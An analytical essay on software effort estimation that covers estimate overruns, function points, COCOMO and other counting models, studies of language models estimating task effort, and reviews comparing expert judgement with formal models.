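Cullum didn't worry much about single tasks, because gains on some generally made up for losses on others. SiP released new software every three or four weeks and, he says, never missed a release date. That was partly because developers, by his account, worked overtime to finish late tasks. He also says that some releases had fewer functions than planned and that others needed an emergency release afterwards.

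The median SiP task with a one-hour estimate took exactly one hour, but a few large overruns raised the average to 1.36 hours, so a hundred such tasks would take about 136 hours. Big tasks took less time than estimated, on average. At SiP's averages, a release with a hundred one-hour tasks and one 100-hour task would take 199 hours, against an estimate of 200. The estimate would be close only because the two biases offset each other, and a release with only one-hour tasks would run more than a third over.

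Jørgensen's appendix lists the estimated and actual hours for all 49 of his tasks, and the totals show that those errors did not cancel out. The estimates add up to 4,347 hours and the actual effort to 5,741.5, an overrun of 32 per cent. Fourteen tasks took less effort than estimated, by a total of 375.5 hours, while 32 took more, by a total of 1,770. One task estimated at 300 hours took 998, which accounts for half of the total overrun, but the other tasks together still ran 17 per cent over.

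Forgotten work is one reason for such totals. In one of the 49 tasks, the estimator forgot to allow for helping the customer with acceptance testing, and the task took 437 hours instead of the estimated 160. Another estimate left out installation and user training. Forgotten work is, in effect, estimated at zero hours, so it can only add to the total. Splitting the rest of the work into smaller pieces does not make up for what the plan leaves out.

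Shared causes also keep errors from cancelling. A customer who keeps changing the requirements delays every task in the project, and so does a bad subcontractor or poor data. The same developer may also estimate all the tasks with the same optimism. Suppose a project has $n$ tasks, each with an error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$ hours, and the errors of any two tasks have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the error in the total is then

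$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,\rho\bigr)}$$

The table shows the typical error of the total, as a percentage of the estimate, if each task is estimated at 10 hours with no bias and a typical error of 5 hours.

| Number of tasks | Independent errors ($\rho = 0$) | Correlated errors ($\rho = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 10% | 24% |
| 100 | 5% | 23% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 22% |

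A plan with 100 tasks and 1,000 hours will typically miss by about 50 hours if the errors are independent, but by about 228 hours if the correlation between them is only 0.2. Adding more tasks then barely helps, because it doesn't shrink the error they share.

In the SiP data, the project is a shared cause of this kind. When Jones added the project to his formula, each project got its own multiplier, ranging from 0.6 to 1.5. Tasks with the same estimate therefore took about two and a half times as long in the slowest project as in the fastest. Knowing the project improved the prediction for a single task only a little, because most of the error on one task has other causes. It matters much more for a project's total, because the same multiplier applies to every task in the project.

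### A five-year maintenance project

SiP's developers underestimated fewer than a third of their tasks, an unusually low share compared with the overrun surveys. *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance* (Pluutus, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, describes a more typical five-year maintenance project at the IT consultancy Netcompany. The team estimated each requested change by planning poker, and the client approved the figure as a budget.

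| | SiP | Netcompany |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks | 8,252 | 1,623 |
| Took exactly the estimate | 37% | 15% |
| Took more | 30% | 53% |
| Took less | 33% | 31% |

Task size could explain part of the difference. The Netcompany changes took about 33 hours on average, whereas most SiP tasks took a few hours at most, and it is easier to estimate a one-hour task exactly than a 33-hour one. The recording units could also contribute, because Netcompany recorded estimates in whole hours and actual time in quarter or half hours. But allowing a margin of 15 minutes only raises the share of accurate estimates to 17 per cent, and a margin of two hours raises it to 39 per cent.

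The team could revise an estimate during the work if the client agreed, and did so at least once for 45 per cent of changes. Even so, 35 per cent of changes at some point exceeded the estimate then in force. These overruns totalled 7,602 hours, or 14.4 per cent of all hours logged. The thesis converts this to about 317 working days, apparently by dividing by 24, but at eight hours a day it is about 950. The 14.4 per cent isn't comparable with the overruns in the surveys, because it leaves out the hours saved on other changes and is measured against revised estimates.

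Changes with many revisions often had small first estimates and grew during the work. Almost half of all revisions (47 per cent) entered the system only after the hours had passed the old estimate. Two people from the project explained that the client could take weeks to approve more hours, and that developers usually saw how much budget was left only when they logged their time.

Pluutus suggests a review whenever a change has used 75 per cent of its estimate. In a test on the project's history, this rule flagged 62 per cent of the moments that came before an overrun, and 44 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. A statistical model with more inputs did only slightly better. The rule doesn't distinguish a change that is nearly finished from one that has barely started, so somebody still has to look at the remaining work.

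Her results may be too favourable to the project. She dropped 409 completed changes because they had no valid estimate or no logged hours, and badly tracked work probably overruns more than the rest.

### Language models as estimators

A language model can estimate effort from a task's written description. Most tests compare the model's estimates with the team's story points rather than with the hours the tasks took. A model could match the story points exactly and still be wrong about the effort, because it would reproduce the team's bias.

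Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, gave four models the titles and descriptions of tasks from 16 projects. Without examples, the models' answers had average correlations of 0.24 to 0.38 with the teams' story points. Five examples from the same project raised the best average to 0.45, which is about a fifth of the variation. An older type of model trained on 80 per cent of each project's tasks reached about 0.33. Two of the four models were small and cheap, and the researchers limited answers to about 20 tokens (word fragments), which left no room for reasoning. Larger models that can reason before answering may well do better.

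The examples help because each team has its own scale, which a model can't predict without them. The clearest evidence comes from Bui and colleagues, who tested a small language model before and after training it on a project's earlier tasks. The table shows the average error in story points.

| Project | Average story points per task | Untrained model | Trained model | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
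| Data Management | 7.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Mesos | 3.9 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Talend Data Quality | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Usergrid | 3.3 | 11.3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Without training, the model's error was larger than the average task size in three of the four projects. With training, it beat the earlier methods in three, though only barely in Data Management. The Usergrid team gave most tasks about three points, so a model that always predicted three would often be close, which makes the very low error for that project less impressive. Usergrid also has only 100 tasks, and Talend Data Quality has 73.

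In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes. To test such estimates, the company also had Claude estimate software tasks for which developers had tracked their time. On a logarithmic scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with the tracked time, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. The gap was smaller for ranking the tasks by length (0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers). Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

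The developers did better, but they had the advantage of knowing the system. If they did the work themselves, they could also adjust it to fit the estimate, which Claude could not do. Correlation also doesn't measure bias, since estimates that are always double the true time correlate perfectly with it.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.83. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a language model read transcripts of work with coding agents and estimate how long the same work would have taken a person without AI. METR compared the model's estimates with only 34 estimates by its own staff, not with tracked time. The model had also seen all of the work, while a developer estimating a new task has only the description.

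Language models are worse at predicting their own speed. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), researchers asked models how many seconds a task would take them and then timed it. The median estimates of the stronger models, such as GPT-5, were four to six times the actual time. They predicted tens of seconds to minutes, roughly what a person would need, for tasks they finished in less than ten seconds.

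## Four counting models tested on fifteen finished projects

Nobody can check step by step how a developer or a language model turns a description of the work into a number of hours. Counting models replace that intuitive step with a formula, at least in principle. Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested four popular counting models on 15 finished business projects. Their average errors ranged from 85 to 772 per cent, but the estimates from the model with the largest error were also the best for distinguishing big jobs from small ones.

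### Counting function points

Allan Albrecht of IBM presented function points in 1979 as an alternative to measuring software by lines of code. The same program can have many more lines in one language than in another, and people disagree about what counts as a line. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990) mentions a list of eleven ways to count lines. Function points measure what a system does for its users, so the count should be the same whatever language the developers choose. Estimators can also count function points from the requirements, before any code exists.

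The counter looks for five types of component:

- Inputs, through which users add or change data.
- Outputs, such as reports.
- Inquiries, which look up stored data.
- Internal files, which are groups of related data that the system itself maintains.
- Interface files, which are groups of related data that the system uses but another system maintains.

A "file" in this sense is a set of data that belongs together, such as everything about customers, and needn't match any file on a disk. The counter rates each component as low, average or high in complexity, depending on how many data fields and files it involves. The type and the rating together give it between 3 and 15 points. This is the count for a small feature that lets employees book meeting rooms:

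| Component | Type | Complexity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | Internal file | Low | 7 |
| Employee list from the personnel system | Interface file | Low | 5 |
| Make a booking | Input | Low | 3 |
| Change a booking | Input | Low | 3 |
| Cancel a booking | Input | Low | 3 |
| Look up a room's bookings | Inquiry | Low | 3 |
| Monthly report on room use | Output | Average | 5 |
| Total | | | 29 |

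The counter then rates 14 characteristics of the whole system, such as performance demands and ease of installation, from 0 (no influence) to 5 (strong influence), and adjusts the total:

$$\text{function points} = \text{total} \times (0.65 + 0.01 \times \text{sum of the 14 ratings})$$

If the ratings add up to 31, the factor is 0.96 and the feature has about 28 function points. It would have 19 if every rating were 0 and 39 if every rating were 5.

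To convert points to effort, the estimator needs to know how many hours a point takes, which can only come from past projects. Connolley cites 24 projects studied by Behrens. Those from 1980 took 18.3 hours per point on average and those from 1981 took 9.4, so the booking feature would take about 510 hours at the first rate and 260 at the second. Individual projects ranged from 2.1 to 47.9 hours per point, so the choice of past projects can easily affect the estimate more than how carefully the points are counted.

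### How COCOMO works

Barry Boehm created COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, in response to a complaint at the American aerospace company TRW. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), which Boehm co-wrote, describes the complaint. In 1976 a general manager told Boehm that he had just signed software proposals worth more than 50 million dollars, and that nobody had been able to explain to him why the figure was not 30 or 100 million. In 1981 Boehm published a formula whose main input is the number of lines of code, along with data on 63 projects.

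The basic version has the form effort = a × size^b, with size in thousands of lines and effort in person-months. The constants depend on the kind of project. For familiar work under few constraints, which Boehm calls organic, $a$ is 2.4 and $b$ is 1.05. A program of 32,000 lines would then take

$$2.4 \times 32^{1.05} \approx 91 \text{ person-months}$$

A person-month in COCOMO is 152 hours, so this is about 13,900 hours. For embedded projects, which are unfamiliar and tightly constrained, the constants are 3.6 and 1.20, and the same 32,000 lines would take 230 person-months.

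An error in the size estimate produces a nearly proportional error in the effort estimate. If the program needs 20 per cent more lines than expected, the organic formula gives 111 person-months, which is 21 per cent more. With 20 per cent fewer lines, it gives 72. The embedded formula is slightly more sensitive because its exponent is larger, so 20 per cent more lines raise the effort by 24 per cent.

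An error of 20 per cent would be small for an estimate made early in a project. Boehm suggests in *Software Engineering Economics* that a cost estimate made when a project is only an idea can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. Once a requirements specification exists, he expects the estimate to be within a factor of 1.5. He set these limits subjectively and meant them to hold about 80 per cent of the time.

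The intermediate version of COCOMO multiplies the result by 15 cost drivers, which cover the product, the computer, the people and the way the project is run. Boehm's worked example is the communications software for an electronic funds transfer network, with 10,000 lines. The embedded formula in this version gives

$$2.8 \times 10^{1.20} \approx 44 \text{ person-months}$$

Faults could cause serious financial losses, so the estimator rates the required reliability as high and multiplies the estimate by 1.15. Handling communication lines is very complex work, so the estimator also multiplies by 1.30. These two drivers raise the estimate to about 66 person-months, and the estimator still has 13 more to rate.

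Some drivers, such as the ratings of the analysts' and programmers' ability, affect the estimate much more than a 20 per cent error in size. Giving both groups the lowest rating multiplies the estimate by 2.07 and giving both the highest multiplies it by 0.50, so opinions about the team can change the estimate by a factor of about four.

COCOMO multiplies its factors instead of adding them, which avoids problems found in an earlier model. That model came from a 1965 study of 169 projects for the US Air Force and added a fixed amount of effort for each factor. Boehm points out that it gave minus 33 person-months for a project with a zero on every factor. It also added 7 person-months for programming in assembly language, regardless of the program's size.

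### Kemerer's test

Kemerer tested COCOMO and function points together with two commercial models. One was SLIM, developed by Larry Putnam, which links size to both effort and calendar time:

$$\text{size} = C \times \text{effort}^{1/3} \times \text{time}^{4/3}$$

The constant $C$ stands for the technology and working methods. According to this equation, stretching a project by 19 per cent, roughly from 10 months to 12, halves the effort. Boehm describes this as the most controversial part of the model. If the schedule is fixed, the equation gives 73 per cent more effort for 20 per cent more lines of code.

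The other commercial model, ESTIMACS, does not need a count of lines of code. Boehm, Abts and Chulani, in *Software Development Cost Estimation Approaches*, explain that it calculates effort from the answers to 25 questions, eight about the organisation of the project and 17 about the system.

The 15 projects came from one American consulting firm. Most were in COBOL, a language for business systems, and they averaged about 200,000 lines. Kemerer put the data for each project into the models, compared the estimates with the actual effort, and then checked how well the estimates would fit after calibration. Connolley, whose thesis Kemerer supervised, gives the results for each model:

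| Model | Main input | Mean relative error before calibration | Variation explained after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | Lines of code | 772% | 88% |
| COCOMO | Lines of code | 581–610% | 53–68% |
| Function points | Component count | 103% | 55% |
| ESTIMACS | 25 questions | 85% | 13% |

Averages of several hundred per cent mean that the estimates were far too high, since the relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 100 per cent. If a model estimates 872 person-months for a project that took 100, the error is 772 per cent. The same arithmetic makes the function point result look worse than it probably was. Someone who estimated zero for all 15 projects would have had a mean error of 100 per cent, slightly lower than the 103 per cent for function points.

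Kemerer also fitted a straight line to predict actual effort from each model's estimates. The last column shows how much of the variation in effort between projects that line explained. Suppose a model estimates 900, 1,800 and 2,700 person-months for three projects that took 100, 200 and 300. Its mean relative error is 800 per cent, but the line explains all of the variation because dividing each estimate by nine gives the actual effort.

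SLIM's estimates were heavily biased but mostly in proportion to the projects' actual effort. ESTIMACS's estimates were closest to the right overall level but were little help in predicting which projects would be large. A firm with no past data would have done best with ESTIMACS, but one with good records could have corrected SLIM's bias and would have done best with that model.

The 88 per cent probably overstates how well the line would fit other projects, because Kemerer tested it on the same 15 projects he used to fit it. With so few projects, a single very large one can also strongly affect the result. When Connolley compared two ways of counting function points on 28 systems, one count explained 93 per cent of the variation in the other, but only 80 per cent without the largest system.

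Kemerer also acknowledged that he took the lines of code from the finished programs. An estimator at the start of a project has to guess them, which may be as hard as guessing the effort. SLIM and COCOMO therefore had almost no error in their most important input, and their results show how well they predict effort in the most favourable case, when the true size is known. Kemerer also ran the other two models on finished projects, but their inputs are easier to estimate early in a project.

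The models that don't use lines of code had much smaller errors before calibration. Kemerer thought this was probably because their developers had built them on business data processing, like the work in his sample. COCOMO's developers later accepted part of the criticism. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced the model's second version, says that COCOMO had increasing difficulty with business software and cites Kemerer.

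### What calibration can fix

The simplest calibration needs only a list of finished projects. The company runs the model on each one and compares the results with the actual effort. If its projects typically took half the effort basic COCOMO predicts, the company changes $a$ from 2.4 to 1.2, and the estimate for a 32,000-line program falls from 91 to 46 person-months. With more projects, the company can also adjust the exponent $b$ so that the model fits large and small projects equally well.

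This corrects a constant bias, so it would have helped SLIM a lot. It can't do much for a model like ESTIMACS in Kemerer's test, whose estimates hardly distinguished large projects from small ones, because applying a constant doesn't fix that.

The correction also goes out of date. A model calibrated on Behrens's 1980 projects, which took 18.3 hours per point, would have estimated his 1981 projects at nearly twice the hours they took. Boehm wrote that he once expected repeated feedback and recalibration to make companies and models almost perfect estimators, but gave up the idea because software development changes too quickly.

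He still considers feedback essential. In his experience, many organisations that regularly overrun throw their estimates away, partly to avoid embarrassment, and so have nothing to calibrate with. The organisations he has seen keep best to budgets and schedules save the inputs and results of their estimates, compare them with what happened, and correct the model or the people.

### Boehm's defence of the cost drivers

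In a written debate with Boehm in *Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen argued that the relation between size and effort is too unstable for a formula, citing an evaluation of 12 data sets in which it varied widely. Boehm agreed that it varies and said this was why models like COCOMO have cost drivers. Basic COCOMO, which uses only size and project type, came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29 per cent of its 63 projects. Adding the 15 cost drivers raised the share to 78 per cent.

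For a project that took 100 person-months, an estimate within a factor of 1.3 falls between 77 and 130. The basic version of COCOMO was this accurate for about 18 of the 63 projects, and the intermediate version for about 49. According to Boehm, several supposed tests of COCOMO had no data on the cost drivers and could only use the basic version, so their poor results were unsurprising.

He also objected that critics counted differently. One study may count physical lines and another logical statements, and some include test programs that others leave out. The hours can also differ, depending on whether a company includes overtime, training or early design work. Boehm and his colleagues found that the data in one evaluation of COCOMO differed by a factor of three from data that followed the model's published definitions.

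These objections explain only part of Kemerer's result. Kemerer tried more than one version of COCOMO, which is why the table gives a range, and the errors were close to 600 per cent for each. An error of 600 per cent means an estimate seven times the actual effort. Boehm doesn't say which study was off by a factor of three, but even if it was Kemerer's and the whole difference had inflated the estimates, correcting for it would still leave them at more than twice the actual effort.

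The 78 per cent is also not a forecast, because it measures how well the model fits the 63 projects Boehm used to build it, whose effort he already knew. Fifteen drivers with several levels each leave a lot of room to fit 63 results, including whatever was accidental about them. Menzies and colleagues, who test models with even more factors on data sets of similar size, warn that such a model could in theory fit almost anything, so it has to be shown to work on projects that weren't used to build it.

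Jørgensen objected instead that people supply the ratings, so a customer can press for a change in those as easily as in the estimate itself. Boehm replied that anyone who wants a lower estimate from the model must at least put a smaller size or a better rating on record, where others can challenge it.

That is an advantage if somebody checks the ratings. When an estimator at the Norwegian company described earlier used a productivity figure well above the company's own records, anyone who compared the two numbers could see the change. Direct comparisons of models and experts address the separate question of which does better overall.

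### How well human counters agree

Function points depend on judgement too, because somebody has to decide what counts as one component and how complex it is. Connolley tested how much this affects the count with volunteer members of IFPUG, the users' group that maintains the counting rules and that paid for the study. At each site, two people independently counted the same real system with the same manual. The counters averaged 1.3 years of experience with function points and a day and a half of formal training.

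In 29 pairs of counts, each count was on average 10.5 per cent away from the pair's mean, so the two counts differed by about 21 per cent of the mean. If the person with the lower count found 500 points, the other would typically have found about 617, and a formula that multiplies points by hours per point would give effort estimates that differ by the same percentage.

The counters agreed more about the total than about its parts. On average, counts of interface files differed from the pair's mean by 47.5 per cent, inquiries by 35 per cent and outputs by 12.4 per cent. Many disagreements were probably about how to classify a component. If one counter calls a component an average inquiry (4 points) and the other calls it an average output (5 points), their subtotals for inquiries and outputs differ far more than their totals.

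Earlier studies had found worse agreement. In one by Low and Jeffery, 22 experienced counters worked from a written specification for a small system of about 58 points. The standard deviation of their counts was 45.5 per cent of the average, and for a second specification it was 33.8 per cent.

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. If counts follow a bell curve, Connolley's 10.5 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 per cent. Low and Jeffery noticed that one organisation's counts were exceptionally scattered, and excluding them reduced the 45.5 per cent to 21.6. Their counters also seem to have used different versions of the rules, whereas Connolley gave everyone the same manual.

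The choice of manual also affected how closely the counts agreed. Connolley had other pairs count with a newer set of rules based on a different way of describing data, and their counts differed from the pair's mean by 17.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent under the older rules. Half of them had used that way of describing data before, and a quarter had neither used nor studied it.

Counting experience didn't clearly make counts more consistent. When both people in a pair had counted for at least two years, their counts differed from the mean by an average of 20.9 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent for pairs of experienced developers who had counted for less than two years. The groups had only 11 and 10 pairs, so the difference may well be due to chance. Connolley also expected counts to be less consistent for small systems, but found no sign of this.

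A disagreement of about 20 per cent makes it hard for a company to tell whether a new tool has made its developers 10 per cent faster. But it is far too small to explain the 103 per cent error in Kemerer's test, so most of that error must come from converting points to effort. Researchers are still working on the counting, though. In *Improving Reproducibility whilst Maintaining Accuracy in Function Point Analysis*, De Freitas, Fantinato and colleagues complain that earlier proposals made counts more repeatable by oversimplifying the rules, which threatens their accuracy.

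### Later tests of COCOMO

COCOMO II, published in 2000, is based on 161 projects and has 22 ratings besides size. Seventeen of them multiply the effort, as before. The other five, such as how familiar the work is and how well the team cooperates, change the exponent, so they matter more for large programs:

$$\text{effort} = 2.94 \times (\text{product of 17 multipliers}) \times \text{size}^{\,0.91 + 0.01 \times (\text{sum of 5 scale factors})}$$

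With every rating at its normal level the exponent is about 1.10, and a program of 32,000 lines takes 133 person-months.

Toka and Turetken, in *Accuracy of Contemporary Parametric Software Estimation Models*, ran a test like Kemerer's on newer models. They used 51 finished projects from the database of the independent International Software Benchmarking Standards Group and did not calibrate the models locally. COCOMO II had a mean relative error of 74 per cent. Three commercial models had lower errors, with SLIM at 41 per cent, SEER-SEM at 36 and TruePlanning at 34.

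This apparently huge improvement on Kemerer's results came in a much easier test. Toka and Turetken chose projects with the best data quality, a moderate size and fairly typical system characteristics. They started with 56 projects and dropped five because the errors were above 500 per cent. The same rule would probably have removed many of Kemerer's projects, because the average errors of COCOMO and SLIM on them were above that limit.

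COCOMO II also lacked information, because the database had values for only 11 of the model's 27 inputs. The researchers set the rest to normal. This fits Boehm's complaint about tests without cost drivers, but missing inputs can't fully explain COCOMO II's error, because TruePlanning had the lowest error with values for an even smaller share of its inputs (15 of 40).

The averages don't really support Toka and Turetken's description of the three commercial models as optimistic. They call them optimistic because actual effort averaged 112 to 119 per cent of the estimates, but the same estimates averaged 4 to 10 per cent above the actual effort. Both averages can exceed 100 per cent. If one job takes twice its estimate and another takes half, the actual effort averages 125 per cent of the estimate and the estimate averages 125 per cent of the actual effort. COCOMO II did lean towards high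 estimates, which averaged 54 per cent above the actual effort.

Menzies and colleagues tested COCOMO II on data that suited it better. They used four sets of projects with complete COCOMO ratings to find out whether decades of newer methods had produced anything more accurate. They left out one project at a time, built each competing method from the remaining projects and used it to estimate the one left out. COCOMO II used its published constants. The scores give the median error as a percentage of the error from random guessing, so 0 is perfect and 100 is no better than a guess.

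| Data set | Projects | COCOMO II | Regression tree | Most similar project | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COCOMO data, 1981 | 63 | 3 | 13 | 30 | 75 |
| NASA, up to 1993 | 92 | 15 | 34 | 33 | 53 |
| COCOMO data, up to 2005 | 93 | 13 | 14 | 22 | 94 |
| NASA, up to 2010 | 17 | 34 | 46 | 49 | 90 |

A regression tree repeatedly splits the projects into groups with similar effort, then predicts a new project's effort as the average of the group it falls into. Two more elaborate methods from recent research did no better. On the newest NASA projects they scored 87 and 100, where 100 is no more accurate than guessing. Menzies and colleagues call this a negative result because nothing they tried beat a model from 2000.

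The top row shouldn't count as evidence, because COCOMO II's constants were set partly from the 1981 projects. The projects in the other three sets were not used to set the constants, and the model's scores there were still good, though weakest for the newest data. On those 17 projects, COCOMO II was not statistically better than the regression tree, the most similar project or even lines of code alone, but with so few projects the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

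On the other data sets, lines of code alone did clearly worse than the full model. Menzies and colleagues attribute this to how much the ratings can change an estimate. By their formulas, a program of 32,000 lines could take from about 5 to 11,000 person-months, depending on its ratings. But no real project has the worst or the best rating on everything, and the calculation depends on COCOMO's multipliers being right, so the comparison on actual projects is better evidence that the ratings contain useful information.

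As in Kemerer's test, the size came from records of finished projects, so an estimate made at the start would be less accurate. The ratings may also be more accurate than ones made at the start if someone made them after the work was done, when a product's complexity is easier to judge.

Recalibrating COCOMO II hardly helped. When the researchers refitted its two main constants to each data set, the score improved by about two points for the older NASA projects and got worse for the other three sets. For the COCOMO data up to 2005, refitting on only eight projects gave a score of 19, compared with 13 for the published constants. Menzies and colleagues conclude that four to eight projects can be enough for calibration. Their results show that calibrating on so few projects does little harm, but they don't show that a company gains much from it when its data already follow COCOMO's definitions.

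By contrast, the work of Kemerer's consulting firm, and possibly its counting, differed from those the models' constants were based on. A company can check whether the published constants suit it by first running the formula on a few finished projects. If the estimates are consistently several times too high, the company needs new constants. If they are too high on some projects and too low on others, new constants won't help much.

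Menzies and colleagues thought the choice of data mattered more than the choice of method, and recommended that companies record the COCOMO ratings whenever they could. They also expected the model to need another update, because COCOMO II's published constants dated from 2000 and by 2016 experienced agile teams were finishing some projects with far less effort than before.

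## Sixteen comparisons of experts with formal models

In *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, Jørgensen (2007) collected every study he could find that compared experts' estimates with those of formal models. He went through the journal papers from an earlier review, searched a library database for conference papers, and ended up with 17 papers. He dropped one because it didn't explain properly where its estimates came from. He sent his summaries of the other 16 to the researchers who had done the studies. Their replies covered 13 of the papers and led only to minor corrections.

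The average expert was more accurate than the average model in ten of the 16 studies and less accurate in six. In eight of the studies, the researchers had built the models, which gave them a reason to want the models to win, but experts were still more accurate in five of those eight. The overall margin of ten to six is narrow, though. If experts and models were equally accurate, experts would do better in at least ten of 16 studies about 23 per cent of the time by chance.

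### Large errors in the laboratory

Counting studies gives a study with 14 estimates the same weight as one with 140. Jørgensen therefore also averaged the relative errors in the 12 studies that reported them, giving larger studies more weight. The mean relative error was 99 per cent for experts and 107 per cent for models. Without one laboratory study, both means were 78 per cent.

In that study, Vicinanza and colleagues asked five professionals to estimate the effort for ten finished projects, and applied uncalibrated COCOMO and function point models to the same projects.

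| Estimator | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Most accurate expert | 32% |
| Second expert | 66% |
| Function points | 107% |
| Third expert | 141% |
| Fourth expert | 146% |
| COCOMO | 758% |
| Least accurate expert | 1,107% |

The experts' average error was 298 per cent and the models' was 433 per cent, so the study counts as favouring the experts. Without the worst expert and the worse model, the averages would be 96 and 107 per cent.

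These errors are much larger than those seen in practice, which Jørgensen puts at 30 to 40 per cent. That figure is the average overrun from the surveys, which is a different measure, but the three field studies that reported relative errors found even smaller ones, between 7 and 20 per cent. The laboratory tasks were unusually hard. Vicinanza's professionals received 37 project attributes in the format of a model's inputs and had no requirements to read or client to question. The least accurate of them came from military software. In another experiment the experts were students, some of whom thought that a 250-hour project with a team of two would take each person 500 hours.

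Three of the six field studies favoured experts and three favoured models, and none found a large difference. They are hard to interpret because nobody assigned the methods at random. In one, a simple rule-based model had a mean relative error of 7 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for experts. But the estimators used the model only when they had experience of similar projects. On such projects the experts' error was 10 per cent, so most of the model's advantage came from being used on easier projects.

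In a Dutch survey, companies that relied more on judgement kept the overrun below 10 per cent on half of their large projects, while companies that used models did so on 28 per cent. Models may still have helped to prevent the worst overruns. None of the 21 very large projects at companies with models overran by more than 100 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent of those at the other companies. But if each of the 21 projects had carried the same 9.5 per cent risk, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that none overran by that much.

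### Choosing a model or an expert

The average for models includes some very bad ones, which a careful company might avoid. In eight studies, the most accurate model can be compared with the average expert, and the model was more accurate in seven. Only two studies let us compare models with individual experts. In both, every model's accuracy fell between that of the most accurate expert and that of the least accurate. In one of the two, each of the 68 professionals estimated only one project, so we can't tell from it who was reliably good.

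A company has to choose its model before it knows the results. In a study of 21 projects, researchers tried three versions of a model they had built themselves. The versions had mean relative errors of 8, 50 and 68 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the experts. Only one version was more accurate than the experts, so a company that picked a version at random would have had a two in three chance of doing worse than them.

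Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing an expert. Among twenty professionals in a study that Jørgensen cites, the correlation between earlier and later accuracy was 0.40. Past errors would have correctly predicted which of two people would be more over-optimistic 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Calibration and inside knowledge

Models did better against experts when they had been fitted to the organisation's own projects. Six studies tested models with standard constants. Experts were more accurate in four of these, the models were more accurate in one, and the other had mixed results. Nine studies tested models built only from local data or data from very similar organisations. The models were more accurate in four of these, experts were more accurate in two, and three had mixed results. These counts are rough because the review's table and appendix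 differ on how well calibrated a few of the models were.

Studies that tested several models on the same projects give better evidence:

| Projects | Experts | Models built from local data | Function points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 business projects | 31% | 53% | 103% |
| 21 projects at one company | 39% | 8%, 50%, 68% | 99% |
| 140 maintenance tasks | 57% | 40% | 71% |

The local models had smaller errors than function points in all three studies. In the two larger studies, the models had a somewhat unfair advantage over the experts, because the researchers built them using data that included projects that finished later. In the study of 21 projects, the models also used the size of the finished software.

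Experts often have information that a model lacks, such as which developer has just solved a similar problem, and Jørgensen considers this inside knowledge important. The experts' mean relative error averaged 157 per cent in studies where they saw only the model's inputs and 36 per cent in studies where they knew more.

The review's appendix casts doubt on this explanation. The models' average error falls just as steeply between the two groups of studies, from about 225 to 31 per cent, although the models never had the inside knowledge. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, probably that the laboratory projects were harder to estimate. Inside knowledge may still help, but these averages don't measure how much.

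Better calibration could also explain why the results changed over time. Experts were more accurate in nine of the first 11 studies, but models were more accurate in four of the last five. Jørgensen notes that the later studies more often used models built from local data.

### Why formulas do better in other fields

In many other fields, formulas predict more accurately than experts fairly consistently. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and found that the statistical ones were usually more accurate. By 1986 he could cite about 90 studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in favour of the expert.

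Formulas have the advantage that they give the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, and that they weight each input by how well it has predicted the outcome before. They should easily be more consistent than software developers, given how much the consultants in Grimstad and Jørgensen's experiment disagreed with their own estimates from a month earlier.

Jørgensen thinks formulas don't outperform experts in software mainly because the relation between size and effort is unstable. Programming languages, tools and types of software keep changing, whereas a disease develops in much the same way from one decade to the next. If this is right, models should become more accurate when a company fits them to its own recent projects, which the review supports, and old constants should stop giving accurate estimates.

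The evidence is mixed on whether constants fitted to old projects still work for newer ones. COCOMO II's constants still worked on later projects in tests by Menzies and colleagues. But the model uses many ratings as well as size, so effort may be fairly stable for a given size and set of ratings even if size alone predicts it badly.

Ihsine and Ihsine fitted models to 58 projects completed from 1983 to 1986 and tested them on 19 completed in the next two years. A formula that used only size was typically wrong by a factor of 1.75, while estimates based on the most similar earlier projects were wrong by a factor of 1.41. This fits Jørgensen's explanation, but the second method also used more information about each project, such as the team's experience, and 19 projects is a very small sample.

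Another difference from medicine is that a project team can adjust its work to meet an estimate. In several of the 16 studies, the teams had worked to the experts' estimates, while researchers calculated the models' estimates afterwards. Such adjustments could explain part of the experts' success even if the relation between size and effort were perfectly stable.

### The debate between Jørgensen and Boehm

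The 2009 debate between Jørgensen and Boehm was mainly about whether models or experts are better at estimating effort. Both men normally favour combining the two, but each agreed to defend one side.

Jørgensen argued that companies and researchers should concentrate on improving expert judgement. Formal models had existed for more than 40 years and were the subject of over a thousand studies and reports, yet few companies used them. Only 15 per cent of journal papers on software estimation had analysed judgement, so there was probably more to gain from methods such as checklists and structured group discussion.

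He also argued that a model can't use many of the facts that matter most. Suppose the project leader has a serious conflict with his best programmer. Everyone in the office can see that this will slow the project down, but the formula has no input for it. Someone could lower the team's rating to allow for the conflict, but the estimate would then depend on that person's judgement of how much harm it will do.

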